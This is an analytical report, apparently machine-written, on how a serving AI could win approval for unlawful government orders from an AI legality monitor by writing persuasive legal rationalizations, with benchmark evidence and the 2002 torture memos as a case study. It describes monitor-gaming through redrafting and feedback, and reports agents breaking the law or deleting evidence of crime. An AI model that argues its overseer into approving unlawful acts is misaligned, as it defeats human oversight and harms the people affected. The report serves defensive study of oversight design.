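# Persuasive legal justification by an AI agent seeking approval from an AI legality monitor

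## Background: an AI that carries out orders and an AI that checks their legality

An AI agent is an AI system that can write text and also use a computer to send instructions, file documents, search records or operate other machines. Governments have started to use AI agents, and some lawyers and AI researchers want legal limits in place before agents take over much of officials' work. One possible arrangement uses two AIs. A serving AI carries out the orders of an official or institution. A separate AI, the legality monitor, reads what the serving AI plans to do and decides on legal grounds whether to approve it, refuse it or escalate it to a human.

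This report covers one of several ways the arrangement can fail. The serving AI writes a plausible legal case for an unlawful order, the monitor finds the case convincing, and the order goes ahead. Nobody has tampered with the monitor, and the AIs have exchanged no secret signal.

### Officials who no longer need anyone's cooperation

Governments act through people, who sometimes refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, treats this as a crucial check on power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks, and he has to earn and keep their loyalty. The report raises the concern that AI could do the work of both. A head of state could then replace workers who might refuse with AI built to obey a single person, and nobody would be in a position to refuse an illegal order. He would not have to automate the whole army, because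 past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

The authors are considering AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, which can beat top human experts at strategy, weapons design and persuasion, and can run robots in place of soldiers. They don't expect such systems to obey blindly by default. They expect pressure for AI that follows the law, particularly in the military, and they worry about how that pressure might weaken. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a rival power hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict.

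A scenario like this shows what could happen but is little evidence of how likely it is. There is better support for its premise that human refusal can prevent harm. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. The same post cites reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, played a part in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the fighting with Iran. When AI helps with targeting, many humans can still refuse, but AI is already involved in the kind of operation where refusal matters most.

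### Building the refusal into the machine

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents for high-stakes settings, especially government, to obey those duties rigorously. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, the person it works for, but it refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The proposal gives priority to core constitutional and criminal law and does not require obedience to every law. It also allows the agent to take some legal risk, since it is often hard to tell in advance how a law will apply.

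They contrast this design with what they call "AI henchmen," which are also loyal but care about the law only because breaking it could harm their principal. They compare a henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. It will often behave well, but it breaks the law when doing so serves its principal, all things considered. So a clean record in small matters is rather weak evidence of how such an agent would handle an order its principal badly wants carried out.

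The reason to stop an illegal act beforehand is that suing or prosecuting people afterwards, the law's usual way of dealing with wrongdoing, works badly against governments. Officials enjoy various immunities, the state often pays damages on their behalf, and a president can pardon crimes. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) list these weaknesses in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* and add that an AI agent would by default lack even the incentives that remain for human officials, such as fear of prison or a damaged reputation.

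*Law-Following AI* describes a prison warden who wants to make an example of a disrespectful prisoner. He forges a physician's note so that the pharmacy withholds the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Today the prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably cover the damages even where he cannot sue the state itself. If an AI agent did the same thing in the warden's place, the prisoner would get nothing, because the statute that allows the suit applies only to a "person," which the AI is not, and the state would have no official's liability to cover.

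The example works only if there is no human behind the AI's decision whom the man could sue. A legislature could also close much of the gap by letting victims sue the government directly, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest for federal agencies. But damages would not restore the man's sight, and that seems to me the deeper weakness of remedies that come too late. Their *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) makes the related point that public servants should refuse an illegal order rather than carry it out and accept the penalty.

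Any later remedy comes too late for a harm of that kind. The more than forty scholars at the workshop disagreed about whether liability could discipline private companies that deploy AI agents, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters a government's human staff. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a random sample of lawyers would be, because they had all chosen to attend a meeting on law-following AI.

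### Adding a second AI

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only on condition that the government first proves, by a specified method of evaluation, that the agents follow the law. A test like this licenses an agent once. It cannot cover every order the agent will later receive, and *Law-Following AI* concedes that present training methods give no strong guarantee of keeping an advanced agent within the law. A second system that looks at each planned action as it comes up would fill the gap. The arrangement would run like this:

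1. An official gives the serving AI an order.
2. The serving AI works out a plan. Much of the legal question can turn on this step, since a lawful aim may come with unlawful means.
3. The serving AI submits the plan to the legality monitor, with the relevant facts and its reasons for thinking the plan lawful.
4. The monitor approves, refuses or escalates.
5. After an approval the serving AI acts. After an escalation the action waits until a human lawyer, a court or some other authority decides.

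Suppose the prison now has a human warden and a serving AI that runs the pharmacy. The warden orders the AI to stop a prisoner's medicine. The monitor should compare the plan with the constitutional rule against deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs, and refuse. Approving the order would be a false approval, while blocking a lawful one, such as a doctor's decision to stop a harmful drug, would be a false refusal. False refusals can also lead to deaths. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. A monitor therefore can't solve the problem by refusing whenever it has any doubt.

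Nobody has settled how an AI should decide what is lawful. *Law-Following AI* considers two approaches. The AI could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions. Or it could predict what a court would decide. This ties its judgment to a human authority, but courts are unlikely ever to rule on many of the rules that bind the executive. The paper also asks what the AI may assume about its own ability to sway the court. It rules out bribery, perjury and hiding evidence, but skillful advocacy is harder to rule out because courts are supposed to listen to it.

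The proposals described so far resemble the two-part arrangement but don't spell it out. In law-following AI, the AI that receives an illegal order refuses it itself. O'Keefe and his co-authors only imply a separate reviewer, when they mention specialist "AI lawyers" that could advise agents and note that some AI safety proposals use trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones. In Forethought's coup report, the reviewer with a veto is a human court, which might block unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. In Forethought's later policy post, AI systems read the records that other AI systems leave and flag suspicious behavior to oversight bodies, such as congressional committees or the courts that supervise US intelligence surveillance, but flagging an action does not hold it until a ruling comes.

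There are good reasons not to let an institution control the monitor that checks it. Leaders want AI that serves them, and they have the authority to push for it. American law adds another reason, because the President can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch. Presidents usually delegate this power to the Attorney General, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel, a group of lawyers in the Justice Department. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse to follow such an interpretation. If Congress could not, a monitor inside the executive branch might have to accept the executive's own interpretation of the law, and the serving AI would only need to cite it.

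Separating the monitor from the AIs it checks also creates a danger, because whoever controls a monitor that binds every government AI has a great deal of power. Forethought raises this concern about committees that interpret the rules for AI systems. If powerful, widely deployed systems deferred completely to such a committee, the committee could stage a coup. A monitor that can only block or escalate actions is less dangerous than a committee that can give orders, but it could still paralyze a government.

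### When the argument is the problem

A legal rationalization is a legal argument built to support a conclusion already chosen, rather than to report what the law most likely requires. The research agenda in *Law-Following AI* briefly notes that we need some way to tell a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation from "merely offering a defense or rationalization." Forethought's coup report is more directly relevant. It warns that military leaders could use AI to "carefully craft justifications" that bring AI systems over to their side. The report gives the idea a single sentence and no evidence, and it assumes the justification would be aimed at the AI carrying out the coup. If a legality monitor were in place, the justification would be aimed at the monitor instead.

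The failure has four parts: the order is unlawful, the serving AI submits a legal rationalization for it, the facts in the submission are true, and the monitor approves because of the argument. Without the argument, the monitor would have refused the same plan on the same facts and law. The forged physician's note falls outside this definition because it is a lie about the facts, and catching it requires someone to check them.

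Covert signaling between the two AIs could also produce a false approval. For example, two copies of one model might coordinate through a cue in the submission that a human reader would miss. The quality of the legal argument would then hardly matter, and rewording the submission could destroy the cue. A persuasive argument remains persuasive when reworded because its effect depends on its meaning. It might also persuade a monitor from a different developer or a human lawyer.

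A monitor can also be disloyal. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalties" for AI systems that appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. Such a monitor would approve its master's orders however weak the arguments for them were. Audits for hidden loyalties aim to catch this kind of monitor, but they would not flag an honest one that is persuaded by a good argument.

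An AI can also simply get the law wrong. *Law-Following AI* reports that on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, while the models tested recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Those figures are old, and the workshop proceedings report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same test. Honest mistakes can affect both lawful and unlawful orders, and they should become rarer as models get better at law. Rationalization, by contrast, pushes errors toward approval, and better legal skill helps the serving AI write a rationalization as much as it helps the monitor detect it.

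These distinctions are less clear in hard cases, where competent lawyers disagree about the right answer. Calling an approval false makes little sense in such cases. An agent can exploit this by writing a submission that makes a clear case look like a hard one.

### Why the monitor needs to hear reasons

Forbidding the serving AI from arguing would probably make the monitor worse, though it is the simplest remedy. To rule on a plan, the monitor needs information about which legal power the official is relying on, which facts trigger that power and whether any exception applies. The serving AI is often best placed to supply this, and a monitor without it would refuse lawful orders more often. Explanations also matter after the event because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings, people need to understand the rationale for an AI agent's decision in order to contest it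 or assign liability.

Some researchers set the reasons out as argument graphs to make them easier to check. These graphs show each step of a legal argument and how it links to the conclusion. The technique has been applied to areas including US trade secret law and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A reader can use a graph to find a missing step, but not to tell whether the author chose the premises to suit the conclusion.

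A ban on rationalization alone runs into the same difficulty. Lawyers routinely and openly argue for conclusions their clients have chosen, and courts depend on this, partly because the other side gets to answer. Review by a legality monitor as described here is one-sided, because the monitor hears argument only from the party that wants approval. The US government's 2002 interrogation memos also came out of a one-sided process. A rationalization can also match a good-faith memo word for word, since the two differ in how the author reached the conclusion. The monitor has only the finished document to go on unless it also sees the serving AI's intermediate reasoning, which *Law-Following AI* suggests the law could use as evidence of an AI's intent.

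## Theory: why a serving AI might argue for an unlawful order, and why the argument is hard to check

In a hypothetical case, a finance minister orders his ministry's serving AI to freeze the main opposition party's bank accounts six weeks before an election. He relies on a statute that parliament passed after a bank run. It lets him freeze the accounts of any "financial entity" for thirty days if the entity's conduct seriously threatens the stability of the payment system. Parliament meant the statute for banks, and a court would almost certainly strike the freeze down, though probably after the election. The serving AI sends the legality monitor its plan and a three-page memo arguing that the statute applies, and the monitor reads the memo and approves the plan.

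Three things have to be true for the approval to come about in this way:

1. Something pushes the serving AI to write the memo, when it could have refused the order or reported that the statute doesn't fit.
2. The law leaves enough room for the memo to look plausible.
3. The monitor can't reliably tell this memo from one that supports a lawful freeze.

Most lawyers would agree that the law at least sometimes leaves such room. It is much less clear whether AI agents have the motive, because nobody seems to have tested this directly.

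### A motive that needs no intent to deceive

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Suppose the developer scores the ministry's AI on how many orders it completes. If the monitor refuses a plan, the order isn't completed, so the training rewards the AI for winning approval even if the developer never meant it to.

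The score depends on the monitor's ruling, which is only a proxy for what the law requires. The two usually agree, and training then teaches the AI useful things, such as dropping an unlawful step or attaching the evidence that a statute calls for. But when the monitor wrongly approves a plan, training also reinforces whatever got the plan approved. After thousands of rulings, the AI could come to write in a way that suits this monitor's weaknesses. This can happen without the AI ever planning to mislead anyone, so a search for signs of lying might find nothing.

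A developer could weaken this pressure by keeping the monitor out of training, but some would remain. A ministry choosing between two products will tend to prefer the one whose plans the monitor approves, so the market would still select to some extent for agents that win approval.

There is decent evidence that language models lean toward conclusions they have a reason to reach. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which models favored a user's stated position over the truth and often wrote reasoning that justified an answer they had already settled on. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that self-justifying reasoning grew steadily as reinforcement learning taught models to make choices that went against a written set of rules.

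The closest evidence from law comes from *DLawBench* (2026), which tests AI models as lawyers in multi-turn consultations and compares their advice with the court record. Models often started from the client's account of the facts and the law, then supported it with real legal knowledge or invented support. The paper calls the result "professionally packaged error." A ministry is also a client, and if its AI starts from the minister's premise that the opposition party threatens the payment system, it will write a competent memo based on that premise.

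These models were advising a client, though, and had no monitor to convince. A lawyer who adopts the client's story in a first consultation may also just be asking poor questions. The finding is evidence of a habit of building a case for a given conclusion, but it doesn't establish that rewarding models for winning approval would strengthen that habit.

### What agents do when breaking the law is easy

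Several research groups have given agents tasks that they could finish lawfully or unlawfully. These experiments provide indirect evidence about motive, because an agent that ignores the law to finish a task might also argue that an unlawful action is lawful in order to finish it.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out either legally or illegally under EU law. The researchers wrote 60 requests by hand, covering data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection, and generated variants to reach 600. In the data protection scenario, an agent working for a car insurer gets a request to summarize an accident from dashcam footage. It has to choose tool settings, such as whether to detect faces, license plates or voices. The researchers checked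 the chosen settings against a list of those they considered unlawful, and ran each request ten times per model.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed within the law in 55.3 percent of runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 percent. (The paper's text reports a gap of 27.4 points, but the figures in its table give 17.2.) Model size made no consistent difference among the three Qwen models tested. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the relevant EU legislation and telling it to comply did not help much.

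The study's design probably inflates these rates. The instructions in the insurance scenario told the agent to be as comprehensive as possible and to use its tools without asking permission, and an agent that switches everything on to comply will break the rules. The researchers also threw out every run in which the model didn't call the required tool, which left only about 30 percent of runs in the worst category. An agent that fails this test may be careless or overeager, and there is little sign that it weighed the law and decided to get around it.

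*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) comes closer to separating carelessness from motive, because it varied what the user wanted. Eleven models had to choose a picture for a website, a piece of merchandise or an investor presentation. The pool held 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar-looking copyrighted photographs from a commercial library. An agent could tell them apart by opening a file's copyright notice. Each task could be done lawfully, and the agents almost always finished it.

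The user either said nothing about copyright, asked the agent to respect it, said the task was urgent, or said it was urgent and told the agent not to worry about licenses. The table gives the percentage of website tasks in which the agent or person picked a copyrighted picture. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 are proprietary models that run only through their developers' services, while Llama-4-Scout is available for anyone to download.

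| | Copyright not mentioned | Told to respect copyright | In a hurry | Told not to worry about licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3 | 10.8 | 40.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6 | 24.2 | 53.3 | 64.6 |
| Human participants | 35.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |

An agent that picked from this pool without checking copyright would take a copyrighted picture half the time. So the first column mostly shows agents that didn't check. Hui and colleagues reviewed 100 violations by three of the models and found that in about 45 percent, the agent had never opened a copyright notice.

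The last column matters more for motive. Telling agents not to worry about licenses raised violations for all four downloadable models and for people, as we would expect if agents simply served their user's wishes. For all seven proprietary models, it cut violations below the level seen when nobody mentioned copyright. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may remind these models of the law. The results for proprietary models count against the motive premise, at least for the models that a government would be most likely to buy in finished form. A government that wanted a more obedient model could download one. The human figures are rough, since 176 people spread over twelve combinations of task and instruction leaves about fifteen for each.

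One pattern among the violations resembles legal rationalization. Some agents opened the notice, saw that the picture was copyrighted and used it anyway. They reasoned that the user must already have secured the rights because the picture was in the project folder, though nobody had told them so. Hui and colleagues group this pattern with cases where the agent lost track of what it had read. Together they make up about 25 percent of violations, and the share of this pattern alone is unknown. In roughly another 10 percent, the agent acknowledged the legal risk but put the user's wishes first.

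Some agents go further and break the law openly. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which agents received instructions to delete evidence of fraud and violent crime. GLM 4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, complied in all ten of its responses, and in nine of them it had reasoned explicitly that it was helping to hide a crime. In some other responses the agent tried to use its messaging tool to warn the police.

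Acting unlawfully is different from arguing that the act is lawful. GLM 4.7 wrote no defense of what it was doing, and a monitor that read its reasoning could have decided easily. The insurance agents offered no legal theory either. None of these experiments had a reviewer whose approval the agent needed, so none could show whether agents learn to argue for approval. They do show that many agents don't treat the law as a firm limit when it conflicts with a task. AI lawyers also readily build a case for the client. Together, these findings make it plausible, though unproven, that an agent would have a motive to argue for an unlawful order. Both of the larger benchmarks tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

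### Where the law leaves room

Legal philosophers call a term open-textured when it has a clear core and uncertain edges. "Financial entity" clearly covers a bank and not a bakery, but deciding whether it covers a credit union or a payment app takes some thought. Legislators use such terms on purpose, since they can't foresee every case, and emergency statutes contain many of them.

Lawyers also disagree on how to read a statute. A textualist goes by the plain meaning of the words, a purposivist by what the legislature was trying to achieve, and an originalist by what the text meant when the legislature adopted it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of method as a design decision that somebody has to make before an AI can follow the law. If nobody makes it, the serving AI can choose a method after seeing what result each one gives.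 In the account-freezing memo, it could read the broad definition of "financial entity" literally. It could then interpret "serious" by the statute's purpose, because a literal reading would hurt its argument, and each step would look reasonable on its own.

Exceptions give the serving AI more room to argue. Suppose the statute forbids freezing money that an organization needs to exercise constitutional rights, "unless delay would defeat the purpose of the order." The serving AI can accept that the statute protects the party's campaign funds and still argue that the exception applies. Whether delay would defeat the order's purpose depends on facts that the ministry supplies.

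*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI researchers have worked hard on training systems to follow rules but have largely neglected what happens when a rule supports several readings. Such ambiguity can lead to inconsistent or arbitrary decisions. The paper also notes that agents often struggle to apply even simple rules consistently when nobody is trying to trick them.

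*EU-Agent-Bench* illustrates the point unintentionally. Its scoring requires a yes-or-no answer on whether a setting is illegal, but Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge that EU data protection law permits some processing for a "legitimate interest" or to perform a contract. They acknowledge a similar problem with copyright, where the outcome can depend on how much was copied and why. A good lawyer could defend some of the conduct that the benchmark counts as illegal, and some of those defenses would be right.

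Kolt and colleagues point to legal tools for narrowing the choice, namely precedent and canons of construction (traditional rules for reading legal texts), but call them a partial solution. These tools help most where courts have already decided many similar cases. There is little precedent for an emergency power that a government has used twice in forty years.

### How much weight a convincing memo deserves

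A monitor that gave memos no weight would block some lawful orders. Suppose the same ministry wants to freeze a company that looks like a charity but runs a prepaid card for two million people and is about to fail. The monitor would at first refuse, because charities aren't financial entities. The serving AI's memo explains that the company holds the cardholders' money and settles payments every night, which are the activities the statute covers. The freeze is therefore lawful, and the monitor should approve it. If the monitor ignores the memo, the cardholders may lose their savings.

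The monitor may also have to check the memo itself. Kolt and colleagues note that in American administrative law, the legality of a government decision can depend on the reasons the agency gave for it.

Persuadability is how much a judge's decision changes with the arguments it hears when the facts and the law stay the same. A judge needs some persuadability to learn from a good memo, but with too much it will follow whichever memo it reads. Later sections cover how persuadable AI judges are in practice. The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to show why the memo writer's skill matters so much.

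Suppose 10 percent of the orders that reach the monitor are unlawful, and the serving AI can write a convincing memo for 95 percent of lawful orders but only 30 percent of unlawful ones. When the monitor reads a convincing memo, the chance that the order is unlawful falls to

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4 percent.

The memo is therefore useful evidence for the monitor. If the serving AI becomes a better advocate and can write a convincing memo for 80 percent of unlawful orders, the same calculation gives an almost 9 percent chance that the order is unlawful, barely below the 10 percent the monitor started from. At 95 percent, the memo provides no information. A convincing argument is evidence of lawfulness only to the extent that unlawful orders are harder to argue for, and the debate experiments test whether they are.

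The monitor should therefore give less weight to how convincing a memo is overall, and more to the parts that are hard to supply when the order is unlawful.

### What to look for in the account-freezing memo

Three weaknesses in the minister's memo are of that kind.

The memo depends on a stretched reading of the statute, which defines a financial entity as "a bank, insurer, clearing house or other body that holds money on behalf of others." On this reading, the party fits the last phrase because it collects dues from its members and spends them on the members' behalf. Read alone, the phrase does allow this. A careful monitor would notice that the same reading covers nearly every church, trade union and tennis club in the country. Parliament is unlikely to have used such a general phrase to give the minister power to freeze all of them. Lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of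 a list in light of the items before it, and courts avoid readings that lead to absurd results.

**Missing contrary authority.** The memo cites a court decision that upheld a freeze on a failing lender. It omits a later decision by a higher court, which held that economic emergency powers don't extend to political parties without a judge's order. The omission makes the memo read more smoothly, and the monitor can discover it only by doing its own research. The monitor also needs to read the decisions that the memo does cite, because checking only that they exist would miss misgrounding. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) describes this error, in which an AI system cites a real case for a ruling that the case doesn't contain.

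According to the memo, the party "moved 40 million out of the banking system in one week, threatening the stability of payments." The figure comes from the ministry, which wants the freeze, so the monitor should check it against records from the central bank or the party's own bank. If the figure is false, the ministry has lied, which is a different kind of failure from the one examined here. If the records confirm the figure, they still don't show a threat to payments. Parties spend a lot before elections, and 40 million is tiny next to a national payment system. The threat is a legal conclusion that the memo puts in the same sentence as a factual claim, and it needs its own support.

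None of these weaknesses proves that the serving AI wrote the memo to reach a chosen result. An honest but hurried lawyer might make all three mistakes, and the monitor should refuse either way. The example is also easier than a real one would be, because its invented country has a clear court decision against the freeze. Without that decision, the argument against the freeze would rest on a canon of construction and a judgment about proportionality, and some competent lawyers might call it a hard case.

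### Ten drafts and one approval

So far the monitor has read one memo. Suppose it is quite good at its job and wrongly passes only 5 percent of memos for unlawful orders. If the serving AI writes ten drafts and each has an independent 5 percent chance, the monitor refuses all ten with probability 0.95^10, which is about 60 percent. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent.

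With twenty drafts, the chance that the monitor wrongly approves at least one is 64 percent, even though its error rate per memo hasn't changed and no single draft needs to be especially clever. An official who saw only the approved memo would reasonably believe that it had passed a check with a 5 percent failure rate.

Real drafts tend to share weaknesses because the same AI writes all ten for the same order, so they aren't independent. A monitor that has spotted the stretched definition once will probably spot it again, which lowers the figure. Suppose the monitor always rejects half of all unlawful orders, however the memo is worded, and passes 10 percent of drafts for the other half. Its average error rate is still 5 percent, but ten drafts succeed about 33 percent of the time. In the extreme case, it passes every draft for one unlawful order in twenty and none for the rest, and the figure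 stays at 5 percent however many drafts the AI writes.

Feedback has the opposite effect. A fair monitor should explain its refusals, but the serving AI can use those explanations to revise its argument. If the chance of a wrongful approval starts at 5 percent and rises by one percentage point with each revision, the chance that at least one of ten drafts is approved is about 63 percent. Nobody knows which effect is larger for any actual pair of AIs, so the 40 percent figure only illustrates how errors can add up and shouldn't be taken as an estimate.

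Both effects are reasons to log every draft, including those the serving AI discards before submitting anything. The log shows whether an approved memo was the first attempt or the tenth. It also shows, more directly than most other records would, what changed between a refusal and an approval. If the serving AI added central bank records that the monitor had asked for, the process worked. If the facts and authorities stayed the same and only the presentation changed, the monitor approved the memo because of its presentation, which is the failure this report is about.

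A log doesn't show selection that happened before it began. If training rewarded thousands of memos for winning approval, the serving AI may write the persuasive version on its first attempt, and the log will contain only that draft.

### Objections

If the ministry's AI is built as *Law-Following AI* proposes, it would refuse the minister, and the memo to the monitor might never be written. This is a good reason to build such agents, but a weaker reason not to worry about the monitor, which is there for cases where the serving AI fails to refuse.

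Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can yet guarantee a refusal. Models can behave well in tests because they recognize the test, a risk the paper calls "performative compliance." Hernandez Delgado also argues that an agent following the letter of the law may look for the nearest action that technically fits the wording, as in the account-freezing memo, while an agent following its spirit must judge what the law is for, which brings back the moral disagreement that following the law was supposed to avoid. Much of the paper's evidence comes from laboratory tests built to provoke misbehavior, so it shows that refusals can fail but not how often they would.

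A law-following AI can also misjudge an order in good faith. It refuses orders it judges to be unlawful, but if training has biased its judgment toward whatever its principal wants, it may sincerely conclude that the freeze is lawful and so not refuse. Kolt and colleagues discuss designing AI systems to accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, as a conscientious official does, instead of merely avoiding penalties. That would help against an agent looking for loopholes, but it would help less with one that has sincerely misread the statute in its principal's favor.

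Many unlawful orders are plainly unlawful, and no memo can make them look otherwise. If the minister orders the AI to empty the party's accounts into his own, no plausible reading of the statute supports the order, and any competent monitor should refuse it. This objection seems largely right to me. Legal rationalization is therefore a threat in the middle range of cases, where the order is unlawful but someone could make a respectable argument for it. Some of the worst abuses may fall outside that range.

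The band isn't fixed, though, because a minister who wants the opposition out of the election doesn't much care which power he uses, and a refusal under one statute may lead him to another with vaguer wording. Freezing the accounts "for financial stability" is a milder-looking way to do what he couldn't do openly. How much protection plain illegality gives therefore depends on how many broad emergency powers a country has, which varies widely.

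Finally, the monitor may be as capable as the serving AI, or a copy of the same model. This should help the monitor, because it can do the same legal research and knows the same canons. It also needs to find only one fatal flaw, while the serving AI has to make every step of its argument hold. If truth is easier to defend than falsehood, the monitor has a further advantage.

But the ministry's AI and the monitor have different jobs and different information. The ministry's AI has the facts it left out of its memo, and it can spend all its effort on that memo while the monitor works through hundreds. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may share the ministry AI's blind spots and find the same strained reading of the law natural. A monitor that stays the same while the ministry's AI trains against it can also fall behind, even if the two started out equally capable. *Grounded but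 Not Immune* cites research in which AI verifiers became less reliable as the systems they checked were optimized against them. That research didn't concern law, but it suggests that a monitor's test results at installation are a poor guide to how well it will do after a year of reading one ministry's memos.

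## The record of government lawyers who justified what their clients wanted

Nobody has run an AI legality monitor long enough to study its mistakes. The nearest substitute is the record of government legal offices, where lawyers tell officials whether a plan is lawful before anyone carries it out. In the United States, the Office of Legal Counsel does this for the president and the executive agencies. Many of its opinions are never reviewed by a court, and usually nobody argues against the plan.

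The comparison to an AI agent and its monitor isn't exact, because these lawyers both write the legal argument and grant the approval. The monitor's closest human counterparts are the few senior officials who read a draft opinion and can object before it goes out.

### What the CIA asked in 2002

In the summer of 2002 the CIA was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a leading al-Qaeda figure. It wanted to use ten harsh interrogation techniques on him, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel he is drowning. The techniques came from a course that prepares American service members for capture. A federal statute makes torture a crime and defines it as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering." The CIA's lawyers asked whether the plan would break that law.

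The Office of Legal Counsel answered with two memos on August 1, 2002. The classified one, the Justice Department's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), went to the CIA and approved the plan. The other went to the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and interpreted the torture statute in general terms. John Yoo, a deputy in the office, drafted both with a junior lawyer, and Jay Bybee, the office's head, signed them.

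The fullest account of the drafting is the *DOJ Office of Professional Responsibility Report*, which the Justice Department's ethics office finished in July 2009. It has gaps because most of Yoo's email no longer existed and nearly all the CIA lawyers and White House officials involved declined to talk.

The CIA also wanted a promise that prosecutors would never charge its officers. In mid-July, Michael Chertoff, who headed the department's Criminal Division, refused to give one. On July 15, Yoo told the junior lawyer that the general memo wouldn't discuss the president's war powers or possible defenses to a torture charge, because nobody had asked about them. The two met White House lawyers on July 16 and began writing sections on both subjects on July 17.

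The investigators thought it likely that someone at the meeting had asked for the new sections, perhaps because Chertoff had refused. But Yoo recalled that he, Bybee and another deputy, Patrick Philbin, had felt the opinion was missing something. Philbin remembered telling Yoo to take the sections out, and Yoo replying, "They want it in there." If the investigators are right, a client who failed to get immunity from one part of the department got something close to it from another. A serving AI could likewise get close to what it was refused by rewriting its memo, especially if it can choose which reviewer to ask.

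### A definition of torture from health benefits law

The torture statute doesn't define "severe" physical pain. Yoo and his colleague looked elsewhere in federal law and found the phrase in statutes on health benefits. Under those statutes, a patient has a medical emergency if the symptoms, "including severe pain," would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious danger to health, serious impairment of bodily functions or serious dysfunction of an organ. In the memo, they concluded that pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or death.

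This doesn't follow. The health statutes mention severe pain only as one symptom that might send someone to a hospital, and they don't define it. A kidney stone can cause severe pain without bringing a person close to death, and some organs fail painlessly. The drafters also strengthened the wording they borrowed, changing "serious jeopardy" to health into death and "serious dysfunction" of an organ into organ failure. Yoo told the investigators that he was only paraphrasing, but they concluded that the changes were meant to support an aggressive reading.

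Looking at how Congress uses the same phrase in other laws is nonetheless an ordinary legal method. Courts also use it, although they treat an unrelated statute as a weak guide. Bybee argued that "severe pain" had no settled meaning in American law and that his office had to apply it to a real case. Someone reading quickly would have seen a familiar technique and a Supreme Court citation.

The discussion of intent was also strained. Readers could take it to mean that an interrogator who hurt a prisoner badly to get information didn't specifically intend the pain. Daniel Levin, who later ran the office, said that by this logic he could legally hit someone on the head with a hammer to make him talk.

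### What the memo left out

The memo's most sweeping claim was that Congress couldn't regulate how the president's forces interrogate battlefield prisoners. The memo didn't mention *Youngstown* (1952), the leading Supreme Court decision on how the president and Congress divide power. Bybee replied that his readers were sophisticated government lawyers who didn't need a primer. But Jack Goldsmith, one such reader, who took over the office in 2003, listed the failure to deal with *Youngstown* among his reasons for rejecting a later memo with the same analysis.

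The memo also argued that an interrogator might escape conviction by pleading necessity or self-defense. Article 2(2) of the UN Convention Against Torture, which the statute implements, rules out any exceptional circumstance as a justification for torture. The drafters relied on the article where it helped them but never told readers how much it weakened the necessity argument. The day before Bybee signed, the junior lawyer reminded Yoo that the first Bush administration had withdrawn a proposed statement preserving self-defense under the treaty. Yoo suggested a footnote about this, but the final memo did not include it.

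Two other details better show how the argument came about. Yoo asked his colleague whether language in an Israeli Supreme Court decision could be characterized as showing that the court didn't consider certain interrogation methods torture. She answered, "Unfortunately, no." The memo still presented this as the best reading of the decision. The memo's claim that "leading scholarly commentators" would accept self-defense was based on a single law review article. When Bybee later questioned the plural, Yoo added a second article, which didn't support the point either.

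The classified memo also omitted earlier American prosecutions for water torture. After the Second World War the United States convicted Japanese soldiers of torturing prisoners with water, and in 1983 the Justice Department prosecuted a Texas sheriff and three deputies for using water torture to get confessions. The investigators conceded that these cases didn't interpret the torture statute and that the methods may have differed from the CIA's, but a lawyer giving balanced advice would have mentioned them.

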